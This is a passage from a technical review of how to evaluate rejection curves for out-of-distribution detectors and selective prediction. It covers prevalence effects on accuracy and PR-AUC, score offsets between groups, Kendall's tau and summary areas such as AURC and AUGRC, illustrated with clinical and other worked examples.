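| 99% | 0.861 | 0.942 | 6.3% | 0.868 | 0.938 | 6.8% |
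| 90% | 0.784 | 0.967 | 3.4% | 0.883 | 0.938 | 6.7% |
| 75% | 0.738 | 0.980 | 2.1% | 0.904 | 0.939 | 6.7% |

The confidence rule would look excellent on an accuracy-rejection curve, but nearly all of the gain in accuracy comes from the easier mix of borrowers who remain. At 75% coverage, the rule has withheld about a quarter of all borrowers and roughly three quarters of those who got into distress. Only 2.1% of the retained borrowers got into distress, so a model that predicted "no distress" for all of them would be right 97.9% of the time, while the predictor is right 98.0% of the time.

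This can happen even when the predictor knows the true probabilities. Suppose that 100 people each have a 50% risk of disease and 500 people each have a 10% risk, and that outcomes match those rates exactly. The predictor reports these risks and calls the 10% group healthy. Its accuracy is 83.3% and its AUROC is 0.70. Chow's rule rejects the 50% group first because they are the hardest to classify, and accuracy rises to 90%, as the theory predicts. But AUROC drops to 0.50, because the predictor can no longer rank the higher-risk group above the rest, and everyone left has the same predicted risk.

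Something similar probably happens in GiveMe. When positives are rare, a predicted risk of 0.5 is high, and a positive with that risk ranks above nearly all negatives, so rejecting that person lowers AUROC. Rejecting a negative with the same risk raises it. But the removal formula divides by class size, and GiveMe has about 14 negatives per positive, so losing a positive moves AUROC about 14 times as far as losing a negative at the same distance from the current AUROC. The remaining positives are mostly those the predictor confidently rated as low risk, and they rank below many negatives.

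AUROC can change in opposite directions on datasets with similar shares of positives. On the Adult dataset, where 24.6% of people are positive, the confidence rule raised AUROC from 0.928 to 0.958 as coverage fell from 99% to 75%. On UCICredit, where 22.1% are positive, AUROC fell from 0.772 to 0.695. The Adult predictor separates the classes much better, so presumably more of its positives have predicted risks near 1 and remain after the rule rejects people near 0.5. AUCROSS raised AUROC on eight of the nine datasets. The exception was a set of photographs in which the positives are cats, where AUROC fell from 0.890 to 0.870 and the method kept 94.5% of cases instead of the intended 75%.

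Hospital data show the same conflict. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, predicted 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from their records and chest X-rays, then rejected the least confident predictions. The main model, MedFuse, had an average AUROC of 0.739 with no rejection, but its selective AUROC, the area under the curve of AUROC against rejection rate, was 0.705. For many conditions the curve stalled or fell at moderate rejection rates, then fell sharply at extreme ones when the retained classes became very unbalanced. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) reports a wider gap for MedFuse on another task, where its AUROC in three age groups was 0.79 to 0.81 but its selective AUROC was 0.55 to 0.63.

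Lechuga López and colleagues blame poor calibration, a mismatch between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The mismatch was only 2.1 percentage points across all patients, but 49.2 points among those who had the condition. However, a well-calibrated model can also have a large mismatch in that group. If a model correctly gives 100 patients a 10% risk each, about ten of them will have the condition, and for those ten it is 90% confident in the wrong answer.

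Another of their results suggests that the position of the scores matters more. When they gave rare positives more weight in training, which tends to push predicted risks upwards, MedFuse's selective AUROC rose to 0.764, even though its overall calibration worsened from 2.1 points to 4.9. Under the removal rule, selective AUROC should rise if the heavier weighting moved the overlap between the classes closer to 0.5. The evidence is suggestive at best, because improvements for single conditions were rarely statistically significant.

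Confident false alarms can also lower AUROC as cases are removed. Srivastava and colleagues found that they caused the late fall in AUROC on retinal images from India. Their models gave some healthy eyes very high disease scores, and a rule that refers cases near the decision boundary never refers those eyes. Almost no diseased eyes score higher, so keeping these healthy eyes lowers AUROC, and the effect grows as other healthy eyes are referred. For their standard network, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.90, above the accuracy of 0.86 with no referrals, but the area under the AUROC curve was 0.86, below the AUROC of 0.94 with no referrals.

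*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* attributes similar dips to the referral of cases on which a model is both confident and correct. Cases I and D in the ten-case example are like this. Removing them lowers AUROC only while some wrongly ordered pairs remain, so the curve can recover at the very end.

All of these studies rejected cases by the predictor's confidence. An OOD score doesn't depend on how far the predicted risk is from 0.5, but it may still be related to predicted risk. Sick people often have unusual measurements, so a detector may first reject the positives with the highest predicted risks. These positives rank above nearly all negatives, so removing them lowers AUROC. An analyst can check for this by plotting OOD scores against predicted risks before drawing any rejection curve.

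### PR-AUC and prevalence

Removing a negative never lowers average precision. It raises the precision at every positive ranked below that negative and leaves the precision at any other positives unchanged. So a detector that rejected only negatives would produce a PR-AUC curve that never falls, even if it chose them at random.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 people are positive, and at some cut-off the predictor flags 80% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. It flags 40 positives and 95 negatives, so its precision is 0.30. Rejecting 375 of the 950 negatives at random raises prevalence from 5% to 8%. The predictor still flags 40 positives, but on average only 57.5 negatives, so precision rises to 0.41. The ranking of the remaining people and the expected AUROC don't change.

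Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the general formula:

precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR/r).

Here TPR (recall) is the share of positives flagged, FPR is the share of negatives flagged, and r is the number of positives per negative. Removing cases at random within a class does not change TPR or FPR on average, so precision changes only because r changes. Williams tested the formula on a simple classifier with 5,000 cases in each class. The predicted precision-recall curve for a test set with only 500 positives matched the observed curve well.

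A detector can easily reject a group in which the disease is rare, even though it has no access to the outcomes. If most of the people with high OOD scores are young and healthy, rejecting them raises the retained prevalence, and PR-AUC tends to rise with it. Rejection can also lower the prevalence, which makes the detector look worse. If the clinic in the example rejected 25 of the 50 positives at random and no negatives, precision would fall to 0.17.

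One remedy is to calculate every point on the rejection curve at the same reference prevalence. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that TPR and FPR from a single test set are enough to estimate precision at any prevalence. Siblini et al. (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, use a fixed class ratio to define a version of PR-AUC that doesn't depend on the test set's prevalence. The natural reference is the prevalence before any cases are rejected.

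In practice, this means weighting the retained negatives. If P′ positives and N′ negatives remain and the reference prevalence is π, each negative gets the weight (P′/N′) × (1 − π)/π. In the example, the weight is (50/575) × 19, or about 1.65, so the 575 remaining negatives count as 950 and precision returns to 0.30. Any rise that remains after weighting comes from a change in the ranking or from chance.

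The unweighted curve is still useful. A nurse who calls every flagged person will find disease in 41% of them after the rejections, compared with 30% before. But any rule that left out low-prevalence groups could have produced that improvement, so it isn't evidence that the detector finds people for whom the predictor works badly.

PR-AUC also differs from AUROC in which mistakes it penalises most. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write both measures as averages over the positives. AUROC is one minus the average FPR at each positive's score. PR-AUC is also one minus an average, but each FPR is divided by the share of all people who score higher than that positive, and the average is multiplied by the share of negatives. Few people score higher than a top-ranked positive, so a false alarm near the top counts for much more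 in PR-AUC.

The ten-case example has two adjacent pairs in the wrong order, B above C and F above G. Swapping either pair raises AUROC from 0.792 to 0.833. Average precision rises from 0.747 to 0.830 if we swap B and C, near the top, but only to 0.771 if we swap F and G.

This preference can favour one group of patients over another. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and improved a model's ranking step by step. Both groups gained about equally when each step was chosen by AUROC. Choosing by PR-AUC helped the high-prevalence group more, and in the more realistic version of the experiment it made the ranking within the low-prevalence group worse. An analyst who picks an OOD detector by its PR-AUC curve may run a similar risk, because PR-AUC tends to rise when a detector rejects the low-prevalence group.

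### Score offsets between groups

AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence in this way, but it does depend on whether scores are comparable across groups. A predictor may rank people equally well within two groups but give everyone in one group scores that are too high, perhaps because a laboratory's instrument reads high. Pooling the groups then lowers AUROC, and rejecting one of them raises it again.

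The pooled AUROC is a weighted average over pairs of groups. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proved this in a study of fairness, and Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, give a version for any number of groups:

AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × AUROCᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (Pᵢ × Nⱼ)/(P × N).

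AUROCᵢⱼ is the AUROC computed on the positives of group i and the negatives of group j, and wᵢⱼ is the share of all positive-negative pairs that these cases form.

Suppose a test set has an in-distribution group of 90 positives and 600 negatives, and an OOD group of 10 positives and 400 negatives. The predictor has an AUROC of 0.85 within each group. Scores in each class are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, but every OOD person's score is about 1.1 standard deviations too high.

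| Positives | Negatives | Share of pairs | AUROC | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | In-distribution | 0.54 | 0.850 | 0.459 |
| In-distribution | OOD | 0.36 | 0.600 | 0.216 |
| OOD | In-distribution | 0.06 | 0.966 | 0.058 |
| OOD | OOD | 0.04 | 0.850 | 0.034 |
| All | All | 1.00 | | 0.767 |

The offset makes it hard to rank in-distribution positives above OOD negatives. It also makes it easier to rank OOD positives above in-distribution negatives, but there are only a sixth as many of those pairs. A detector that gives the OOD people the highest scores would reject them all by a rejection rate of 37%, and AUROC would then be 0.85. The predictor ranks OOD people against each other exactly as well as it ranks everyone else, so this result doesn't show that it fails on them.

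Subtracting the offset from the OOD scores would also give an AUROC of 0.85, with nobody rejected. Only 2.4% of the OOD people are positive, compared with 13% of the others, so a well-calibrated predictor would give the OOD group lower scores on average. Lowering their scores by about another 1.2 standard deviations accounts for this difference and raises the pooled AUROC to 0.877. In this example, rejection leaves 410 people without a prediction and gives the clinic a worse ranking than correcting the scores would. Both the correction and the rejection curve require some outcome data from the OOD group.

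A gap between the cross-group values isn't always an error. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on the data behind COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. The model scored defendants on how likely they were not to reoffend. Its AUROC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among White defendants. When it compared a Black defendant who did not reoffend with a White defendant who did, it ranked the Black defendant higher in 60.4% of pairs. When the White defendant was the one who did not reoffend, it ranked the White defendant higher in 81.3% of pairs. The scores were well calibrated within each group, so removing the gap would have meant giving up some calibration.

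*Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) uses the same decomposition and changes the order between groups after training, without changing the predictor. Whether a clinic should do this depends on if the gap comes from faulty measurement or a real difference in risk.

Rejection can also raise AUROC as intended, by removing a group whose members the predictor ranks badly. Sudjianto and Liu give an example with six people in two groups of three. The pooled AUROC is 0.889, but it is 1 within the first group and 0.5, no better than chance, within the second. Rejecting the second group raises AUROC to 1. The curve has the same shape as in the offset example, so distinguishing the two cases requires the AUROC within the rejected group, along with other checks that a later section describes.

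### Choosing what to plot

Accuracy suits a system that acts on a fixed cut-off when missed cases and false alarms are about equally harmful. Few medical predictors meet both conditions. When the disease is rare, a detector also scores higher on accuracy by rejecting sick people, as the GiveMe results show.

AUROC is the better default for comparing detectors before anyone has chosen a cut-off. It weights all ranking mistakes equally, and randomly removing cases from one class doesn't change it on average. But a detector with a high AUROC can still have low precision. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing performance measures for image analysis, simulates a rare condition for which a model has an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of only 0.32.

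PR-AUC suits a clinic that can follow up only the highest-ranked people and where false alarms are a serious problem. McDermott and colleagues show that rare positives alone aren't a good reason to use it, though many papers recommend it on that basis. If missing a sick person is the worse mistake, errors low in the ranking matter most, and PR-AUC gives those errors the least weight. A PR-AUC curve should come with a version at a fixed reference prevalence.

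If the cut-off is fixed, we can plot precision and recall directly. Hendrickx and colleagues list several earlier alternatives to accuracy on the vertical axis, including F-scores, which combine precision and recall in one number. Fischer and Wollstadt (2023), in *Precision and Recall Reject Curves*, plot the two separately. Among retained people, the precision reject curve shows the share of those flagged who are positive, and the recall reject curve shows the share of positives whom the predictor flags. They abbreviate the precision reject curve to PRC, which other authors use for the ordinary precision-recall curve.

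Fischer and Wollstadt tried the curves on 147 patients with adrenal tumours, 45 of them malignant. Accuracy rose as they rejected more of the uncertain cases, but precision and recall fell at high rejection rates, which the accuracy curve alone would not have shown. When they kept at least 80% of patients, the precision curve had much the same shape as the accuracy curve, and only the recall curve differed. With so few patients, the results at high rejection rates depend on a handful of malignant tumours.

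The recall reject curve leaves rejected positives out of its denominator, so it can understate how many positives go unflagged. In the ten-case example with a cut-off of 0.5, recall falls from 3/4 at zero rejection to 2/3 at a rejection rate of 40%. But the predictor now flags only two of the original four positives, or half, because D, whom it would have flagged correctly, has been rejected. This may not matter if rejected people go to a doctor who examines them all. If they get no prediction instead, the share of all positives flagged is a less misleading figure, and it cannot rise as more cases are rejected.

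Every rejection curve should have a plot of retained prevalence below it on the same horizontal scale, preferably with the number of retained positives. For GiveMe, this plot would have shown prevalence falling from 6.3% to 2.1%, which explains why accuracy looked so good. If prevalence rises, PR-AUC may be climbing for the same reason as in the random-rejection example. If prevalence stays flat, a prevalence effect is unlikely, but there could still be an offset between groups, since two groups can have the same prevalence and still have scores on different scales.

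## Summarising a curve with Kendall's tau and with areas

Tosaki and colleagues compared five detectors on three diseases, which makes fifteen curves for each performance measure. Nobody can rank that many curves reliably by eye, so most studies also reduce each curve to a few numbers. Some of these numbers measure how steadily a curve rises and others how far, and a detector can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

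### Counting pairs of points

Kendall's tau compares every pair of points on a curve. A pair agrees if the point with the higher rejection rate also has the higher performance, and disagrees if that point has the lower performance. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1, for a curve that falls at every step, to 1, for a curve that rises at every step.

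The AUROC curve in the ten-case example has five points (0.792, 0.900, 0.938, 0.917 and 0.889), which form ten pairs. The baseline is lower than all four later values, which gives four agreeing pairs. The value at 10% is lower than those at 20% and 30%, which gives two more. The other four pairs disagree, so tau is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.20. Without ties, the share of agreeing pairs is (1 + tau)/2, here 60%.

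Average precision has the same value at 20% and 30%, and again at 10% and 40%. These two pairs neither agree nor disagree. The usual correction for ties is tau-b:

tau-b = (C − D) / √((M − Tᵣ) × (M − Tₚ)).

C and D are the numbers of agreeing and disagreeing pairs, M is the total number of pairs, and Tᵣ and Tₚ are the numbers of pairs with equal rejection rates and equal performance, respectively. The five rejection rates all differ, so Tᵣ is zero. With six agreeing pairs, two disagreeing pairs and two ties, tau-b is (6 − 2)/√(10 × 8), or 0.45. Without the correction for ties, it would be 0.40. The accuracy curve has three agreeing pairs, seven disagreeing pairs and no ties, so its tau is −0.40.

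Rounding errors in software can turn a tie into a tiny rise or fall, which changes tau-b. One such error would change the 0.45 for average precision to 0.53 or 0.32, so it is best to round the values to about ten decimal places before counting pairs. Tau-b also cannot reach 1 for a curve with a flat stretch, even if the curve never falls. For example, a curve that goes from 0.80 to 0.90 at the first step and then stays there has four agreeing pairs and six ties, which gives a tau-b of 0.63.

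Like Kendall's tau, AUROC is based on counting pairs. *Ranking Data with Continuous Labels through Oriented Recursive Partitions* (2018) shows that if p is the prevalence, then 2p(1 − p) × AUROC is the probability that two randomly drawn people have different outcomes and the model ranks them correctly. Computing tau for an AUROC-rejection curve therefore involves counting pairs of people at each rejection rate and then pairs of points on the curve.

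### What "stable" improvement means

Tosaki and colleagues call an improvement stable if performance keeps rising as the rejection rate increases, and they interpret a higher tau as greater stability. Stability is useful because a clinic rarely gets exactly the rejection rate it planned. A threshold that rejected 20% of last year's patients may reject 27% of this year's. If the curve rises steadily, the extra rejections at least do not lower performance on the remaining patients.

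"Stable" here describes the shape of one curve from one set of people, and another sample might give a different curve. The standard significance test for tau cannot show whether the shape would hold in another sample, because it treats the points as independent when neighbouring points share nearly all their cases.

Pearson's correlation instead measures how close the points lie to a straight line, but a good curve need not be straight, and under Chow's rule it flattens. For example, a curve with the values 0.80, 0.88, 0.90, 0.905 and 0.906 rises at every step, so its tau is 1, but its Pearson's correlation is only 0.83 because the rise slows down. Tau also stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation, so an analyst who plots the log-odds of AUROC instead of AUROC gets the same tau but a different Pearson's correlation.

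Other researchers use tau for similar questions. *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* (2020), for example, uses it to find out whether a classification score rises or falls as the number of instances or attributes grows.

### What tau misses

Tau does not measure the size of the changes in a curve. A curve that rises from 0.800 to 0.804 in steps of 0.001 has a perfect tau of 1, but few clinics would turn away 40% of their patients for a gain of 0.004. A curve with the values 0.80, 0.90, 0.899, 0.898 and 0.897 has a tau of −0.20 because six of its ten pairs are discordant, even though every rejection rate above zero improves on the baseline by about 0.10.

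Tau can also be positive when rejection lowers AUROC. If AUROC drops from 0.80 to 0.70 at the first step and then recovers to 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73, tau is 0.20. The ten-case AUROC curve has the same tau, although it is above its baseline at every rejection rate and this curve is below its own.

So the sign of tau does not show whether rejection helps. Tosaki and colleagues write that the coefficient is positive if their method improves performance from the baseline, but the last two curves are both counterexamples. Tau treats the baseline as one point among many, although only the baseline describes what happens if the clinic does not use the detector.

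Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, wanted to measure how quickly classifiers of Android malware get worse from month to month. Tau doesn't measure how large a change is, so they replaced it with the Theil–Sen slope, which is the median of the slopes between all pairs of points. On their data, the two measures ranked sixteen methods almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but the slope has units, so a reader can see how much performance a method loses each month.

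The Theil–Sen slope separates slow rises from faster ones on a rejection curve, but it can miss a sudden jump. For every ten percentage points of rejection, it is 0.001 for the creeping curve and 0.016 for the ten-case AUROC curve. For the curve that jumps to 0.90 and then slips, it is −0.001. Most pairs of points lie after the jump, so the median slope doesn't reflect it, even though it is the only change that matters.

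### How the grid changes tau

Tau also depends on choices unrelated to the detector, most obviously the highest rejection rate. In the ten-case example, tau for AUROC is 1 if the curve stops at 20%, 0.67 at 30%, 0.20 at 40% and 0.47 at 50%. An analyst who chose the endpoint after seeing the curve could report almost any of these values.

Leaving out the baseline can reverse the sign of tau. The four AUROC values from 10% to 40% have two agreeing pairs and four disagreeing pairs, so tau falls from 0.20 to −0.33. Both values are correct, but tau without the baseline describes only whether more rejection is better than less, while including the baseline means it also reflects whether rejection helps at all.

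The baseline has less effect on tau when the points are closer together. On a curve with m points, the baseline is in 2/m of the pairs, which is 40% with five points. If we instead remove one person at a time from a test set of 312, up to a rejection rate of 40%, the curve has 125 points and the baseline is in only 1.6% of the pairs. For a curve that jumps at the first step and falls slightly at every later one, tau is 4/m − 1. With steps of 10%, tau is −0.20. With steps of 1%, and the whole jump still in the first step, tau is −0.90, although the improvement over the baseline is the same.

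Uneven spacing adds a further distortion, because the part of the curve with the most points contributes the most pairs.

Easy comparisons can raise tau. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) re-examined a tau of 0.89 between two rankings of 75 search systems, one based on human judgements and the other on a language model's. Some of the systems were so poor that any method would rank them last, and tau fell to 0.84 when the bottom 15 were removed. Similarly, when a rejection curve climbs steeply at first and then reaches a noisy plateau, placing more grid points on the climb raises tau.

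Tau is still useful for comparing two detectors on the same people, with the same grid and endpoint, but tau values from different papers are generally not comparable.

### Measures of size

Three simple numbers measure the missing magnitude. The gain at a fixed rate is the performance at a rejection rate chosen in advance, minus the baseline. The peak gain is the largest such difference on the curve. The mean gain is the average difference over all rejection rates above zero.

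| Curve (rejection rates 0% to 40%) | Tau or tau-b | Gain at 40% | Peak gain and its rate | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creeps from 0.800 to 0.804 | 1.00 | 0.004 | 0.004 at 40% | 0.003 |
| Jumps to 0.90, then slips to 0.897 | −0.20 | 0.097 | 0.100 at 10% | 0.099 |
| Drops to 0.70, then recovers to 0.73 | 0.20 | −0.070 | none | −0.085 |
| Ten-case AUROC | 0.20 | 0.097 | 0.146 at 20% | 0.119 |
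| Ten-case average precision | 0.45 | 0.170 | 0.203 at 20% and 30% | 0.186 |
| Ten-case accuracy | −0.40 | −0.033 | 0.078 at 10% | 0.027 |

The gain at a fixed rejection rate is the easiest summary to act on, since it describes a system that someone could run. But a single point may be unrepresentative by chance, and a reader interested in a different rate learns little from it. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, therefore reports the error rate at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

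A small gain may also reflect the predictor instead of the detector. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) recommend checking this first by working out the highest accuracy a perfect detector could reach. They asked eight small language models to diagnose very rare diseases, and the best model's first answer was right in 4.6% of cases. If a system keeps only 10% of those cases, its accuracy on them cannot exceed 46%, even with a perfect detector.

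The peak gain means little without the rejection rate at which it occurs. A rise of 0.10 from rejecting 5% of patients is much more attractive than the same rise from rejecting 40%, so Tosaki and colleagues give both numbers. The peak also tends to be too high because it is the maximum of many noisy values.

The mean gain is the best single number to report alongside tau because it uses every point and compares each one with the baseline. Its value depends on how the average is defined. For the ten-case AUROC curve, the mean over the four non-zero rates is 0.119. Counting the baseline as a fifth point with zero gain lowers it to 0.095, and dividing the area between the curve and the baseline by the width of the range gives 0.107. The three values are nearly equal on a fine grid.

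A metric can have a high mean gain and still be below its baseline at some rejection rates. In the ten-case example, accuracy has a mean gain of 0.027 but is below the baseline at a rejection rate of 40%. The tau of −0.40 is some indication of this.

### AURC and excess AURC

Researchers who study selective classification more often average over the whole curve. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) proposed the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. Their score was a classifier's confidence, but the calculation works equally well with an OOD score. Sort the cases so that the one with the lowest OOD score comes first, and let Rₖ be the error rate among the first k cases. Then

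AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)/n,

and lower values are better.

In the ten-case example, the detector keeps people in the order J, A, C, E, H, G, D, I, F, B. The predictor is wrong about E, G and B, in positions 4, 6 and 10. The error rate is zero for the first three retained sets, then 0.250, 0.200, 0.333 and so on, ending at 0.300 when everyone remains. The average over the ten sets is 0.184. A random order would give 0.300 on average, the predictor's overall error rate.

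The detector looks good by this measure, even though accuracy fell between rejection rates of 10% and 40%. This is because AURC also covers rejection rates of 70%, 80% and 90%, where only the correctly classified J, A and C are left. Franc and colleagues describe AURC as the expected error of a system with coverage drawn uniformly at random, but few clinics would choose a rejection rate that way.

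Hendrickx and colleagues use the same abbreviation, AURC, for the area under the accuracy-reject curve, where higher is better. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call that area AURAC in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and refused the questions on which the meanings varied most. On the same grid, AURAC is one minus the risk-based AURC.

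AURC depends on the quality of the predictor as well as the score, because a predictor that makes few errors has a low AURC with almost any score. Geifman and colleagues tried to remove the predictor's effect by subtracting the AURC of a perfect score, which ranks every error behind every correct prediction. The difference is the excess AURC, or e-AURC. If r is the error rate, the perfect AURC is approximately r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). Their example was a network that misclassified about 29% of 10,000 test images. A perfect score would reach zero errors at 71% coverage and have an AURC of 0.048.

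In the ten-case example, the perfect AURC is 0.065, so e-AURC is 0.184 − 0.065 = 0.119. But e-AURC still depends on the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor has error rate r, a random score has an e-AURC of about −(1 − r) ln(1 − r). This is 0.09 at a 10% error rate and 0.25 at 30%, although the score is equally useless in both cases. For this reason, Herzog and colleagues, who use e-AURC as their main measure, read it together with the classifier's ordinary performance. Cattelan and Silva have proposed dividing e-AURC by its value for a random score, so that a perfect score gets 0 and a random one gets 1.

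Published values of AURC also depend on how the authors compute it. Albzour and Lam join the points with straight lines and divide by the width of the range from 1/n to 1. For the ten-case example, this gives 0.188 instead of 0.184. For tied scores, *ShiftGuard* uses the expected error rate over random orders of the tied cases. Pooling matters more than these choices. When Herzog and colleagues pooled 30 months of data into one ranking, only 3.7% of the pairs they compared came from the same month, and two methods swapped places.

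### The objection to averaging over retained sets

AURC gives every retained set the same weight, although the sets differ greatly in size. If the prediction for the person with the lowest OOD score is wrong, that error counts in every set, and it makes the error rate 100% when only that person is retained.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact weights. In a large sample, AURC is the average of each case's loss multiplied by −ln(q), where q is the share of cases that the system keeps longer than that one. The weights average 1. A case in the middle of the order has a weight of 0.69. If only 10% of cases stay longer, the weight is 2.3, and if only 1% do, it is 4.6. In a test set of 312 people, the last person to remain has a weight of 6.3, and this maximum grows with the size of the test set.

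Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to this in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. The error rate on a retained set describes the risk for people whose predictions the system has accepted, which is the right quantity once the threshold is fixed. They argue that an evaluation over all thresholds should instead use the probability of an undetected error among all incoming cases, not just accepted ones.

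They therefore divide the number of retained errors by the number of all cases and call the result generalized risk, which is the error rate that Chow used. AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage. Each error counts in proportion to the share of coverage levels at which it is retained, so no error can count more than twice as much as the average case.

AUGRC has a closed formula:

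AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

Here a is the predictor's accuracy on all cases. AUROC_f, the failure AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen correct one. Its positives are the predictor's mistakes, so it differs from both the predictor's own AUROC and the detection AUROC.

The ten-case example has 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction. E has a higher OOD score than three of the correctly classified people, G has a higher score than four, and B has a higher score than all seven. The failure AUROC is therefore 14/21, or 0.667, and AUGRC is 0.333 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3²/2 = 0.115.

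If we use the OOD score of a randomly drawn case as the threshold, AUGRC is the probability that a second random case is both retained and wrong. Traub and colleagues describe it as the probability that two random cases are both errors, or that one is an error and the model is more confident about it than about the other, but that probability is twice the AUGRC. Rejecting cases at random lowers generalized risk, as it does Chow's error rate, so an AUGRC should be compared with that of a random score, (1 − a)/2. In the example this is 0.150, and the best possible value is 0.045.

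The next table keeps the ten-case predictor and its three errors but changes where the errors come in the detector's order. Position 1 is the person the detector rejects last.

| Positions of the three errors | Failure AUROC | AURC | e-AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 10 (the original detector) | 0.667 | 0.184 | 0.119 | 0.115 |
| 1, 9, 10 | 0.667 | 0.324 | 0.259 | 0.115 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 0.571 | 0.197 | 0.132 | 0.135 |
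| Random order, on average | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.235 | 0.150 |
| 8, 9, 10 (perfect) | 1.000 | 0.065 | 0.000 | 0.045 |

The detector in the second row rejects two of the three errors first and keeps the third until the end. It separates wrong from correct predictions as well as the original detector does, but its AURC is worse than that of a random order. The detector in the third row separates them less well than the second does but has a much lower AURC, almost entirely because of one error.

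Traub and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. On a standard set of small photographs, one model had higher accuracy and a better failure AUROC than another, yet the other had the better AURC. The more accurate model made 446 errors, and four of them, all made with very high confidence, were mainly responsible for its worse curve. Those four photographs were ambiguous or mislabelled. A medical test set can contain similar cases, such as a person with undiagnosed diabetes whom the records list as healthy.

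To see how often the choice matters, they ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets by each measure, using 500 bootstrap samples per dataset. AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets. Each measure gave stable rankings, so the disagreement probably comes from the measures rather than from noise in the test data.

### How far the objection reaches

Traub and colleagues extend their criticism to areas under accuracy-rejection curves, which contain the same information as AURC, and to the area under an AUROC-rejection curve, which Pugnana and Ruggieri use. In the ten-case example, the wrongly ordered pair of E and G makes up 1/24 of all pairs at the start but 1/9 of the remaining pairs at a rejection rate of 40%, although nothing about the two people has changed.

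The objection also applies in principle to the mean gain, which averages over retained sets too, but the effect is mild if the curve stops early. In a curve that ends at 40% rejection, an error that the detector never rejects counts at most about 1.3 times as much in the mean accuracy as at the baseline. For AUROC, a wrongly ordered pair counts about 1.7 times as much if both classes shrink at the same rate. The weights become very large only near 100% rejection, which is another reason to leave that end out of any average.

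Areas based on other measures can even score a less accurate predictor above a more accurate one. The *Shifts* benchmark uses an area based on the F1 score, and Traub and colleagues derive its value for a perfect uncertainty score. Their formula gives 0.61 for a predictor that is always right and 0.71 for one that is right 56% of the time.

Herzog and colleagues considered AUGRC but chose to keep e-AURC because it puts heavy weight on confident errors, a weighting that others regard as a flaw. They worry about malware that a classifier confidently calls harmless, because no reasonable threshold would send it to an analyst. One detector in their study relies on the assumption that unfamiliar apps are the most likely to be misclassified, but the errors were concentrated at low OOD scores. A measure that emphasises the cases rejected last makes such a failure hard to overlook. The two measures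 still ranked the study's sixteen methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

The disagreement is therefore partly about which errors a user most wants to avoid. For comparing methods in general, Traub and colleagues have the better argument, because a few mislabelled cases can decide an AURC comparison without the reader being able to tell. For a user who would be harmed mainly by confident errors, reporting the error rate among, say, the 10% of cases with the lowest scores is clearer than leaving that preference implicit in an area.

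Jiang and colleagues point out that AUGRC ranks two scores exactly as the failure AUROC does when both are used with the same predictor, because accuracy is then the same. Reporting both metrics for five OOD detectors on one diabetes model therefore adds no independent evidence. AUGRC becomes informative when the predictors also differ, but Kuboyama (2026) shows in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* that the details of the calculation then matter. Adding up generalized risk at each retained-set size, instead of joining the points with straight lines, increases AUGRC by the error rate divided by 2n. In the ten-case example, this raises it from 0.115 to 0.130. When two predictors have different error rates, the extra term can change which one ranks better.

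AUGRC also needs a loss for each person, which AUROC does not provide. To calculate AUGRC, an analyst who has drawn an AUROC-rejection curve must first choose a cut-off on predicted risk. The result then has the usual problems of accuracy when the disease is rare.

Treating all errors as equally harmful causes a further problem. *UtilityBench* (2026), a test of language models in which some errors are more harmful than others, proves that AURC is the same for two systems that differ only in which of two errors comes first. The same is true of any measure that uses only the sequence of right and wrong answers, including AUGRC in its usual form. In the ten-case example, E and B are false alarms and G is a missed case. If a missed case is five times as harmful as a false alarm, weighting the errors by harm gives an area of 0.295. If G and B exchanged OOD scores, so that the missed case was rejected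 first, the weighted area would be 0.135. The unweighted AUGRC is 0.115 in both cases. The definition of generalized risk allows unequal losses, so using them avoids the problem.

### Which numbers to report

The objection applies only to averaging the curve over rejection rates. Traub and colleagues say explicitly that the error rate on the retained set is the right measure at one chosen rejection rate, for example when telling a patient how likely an accepted prediction is to be wrong.

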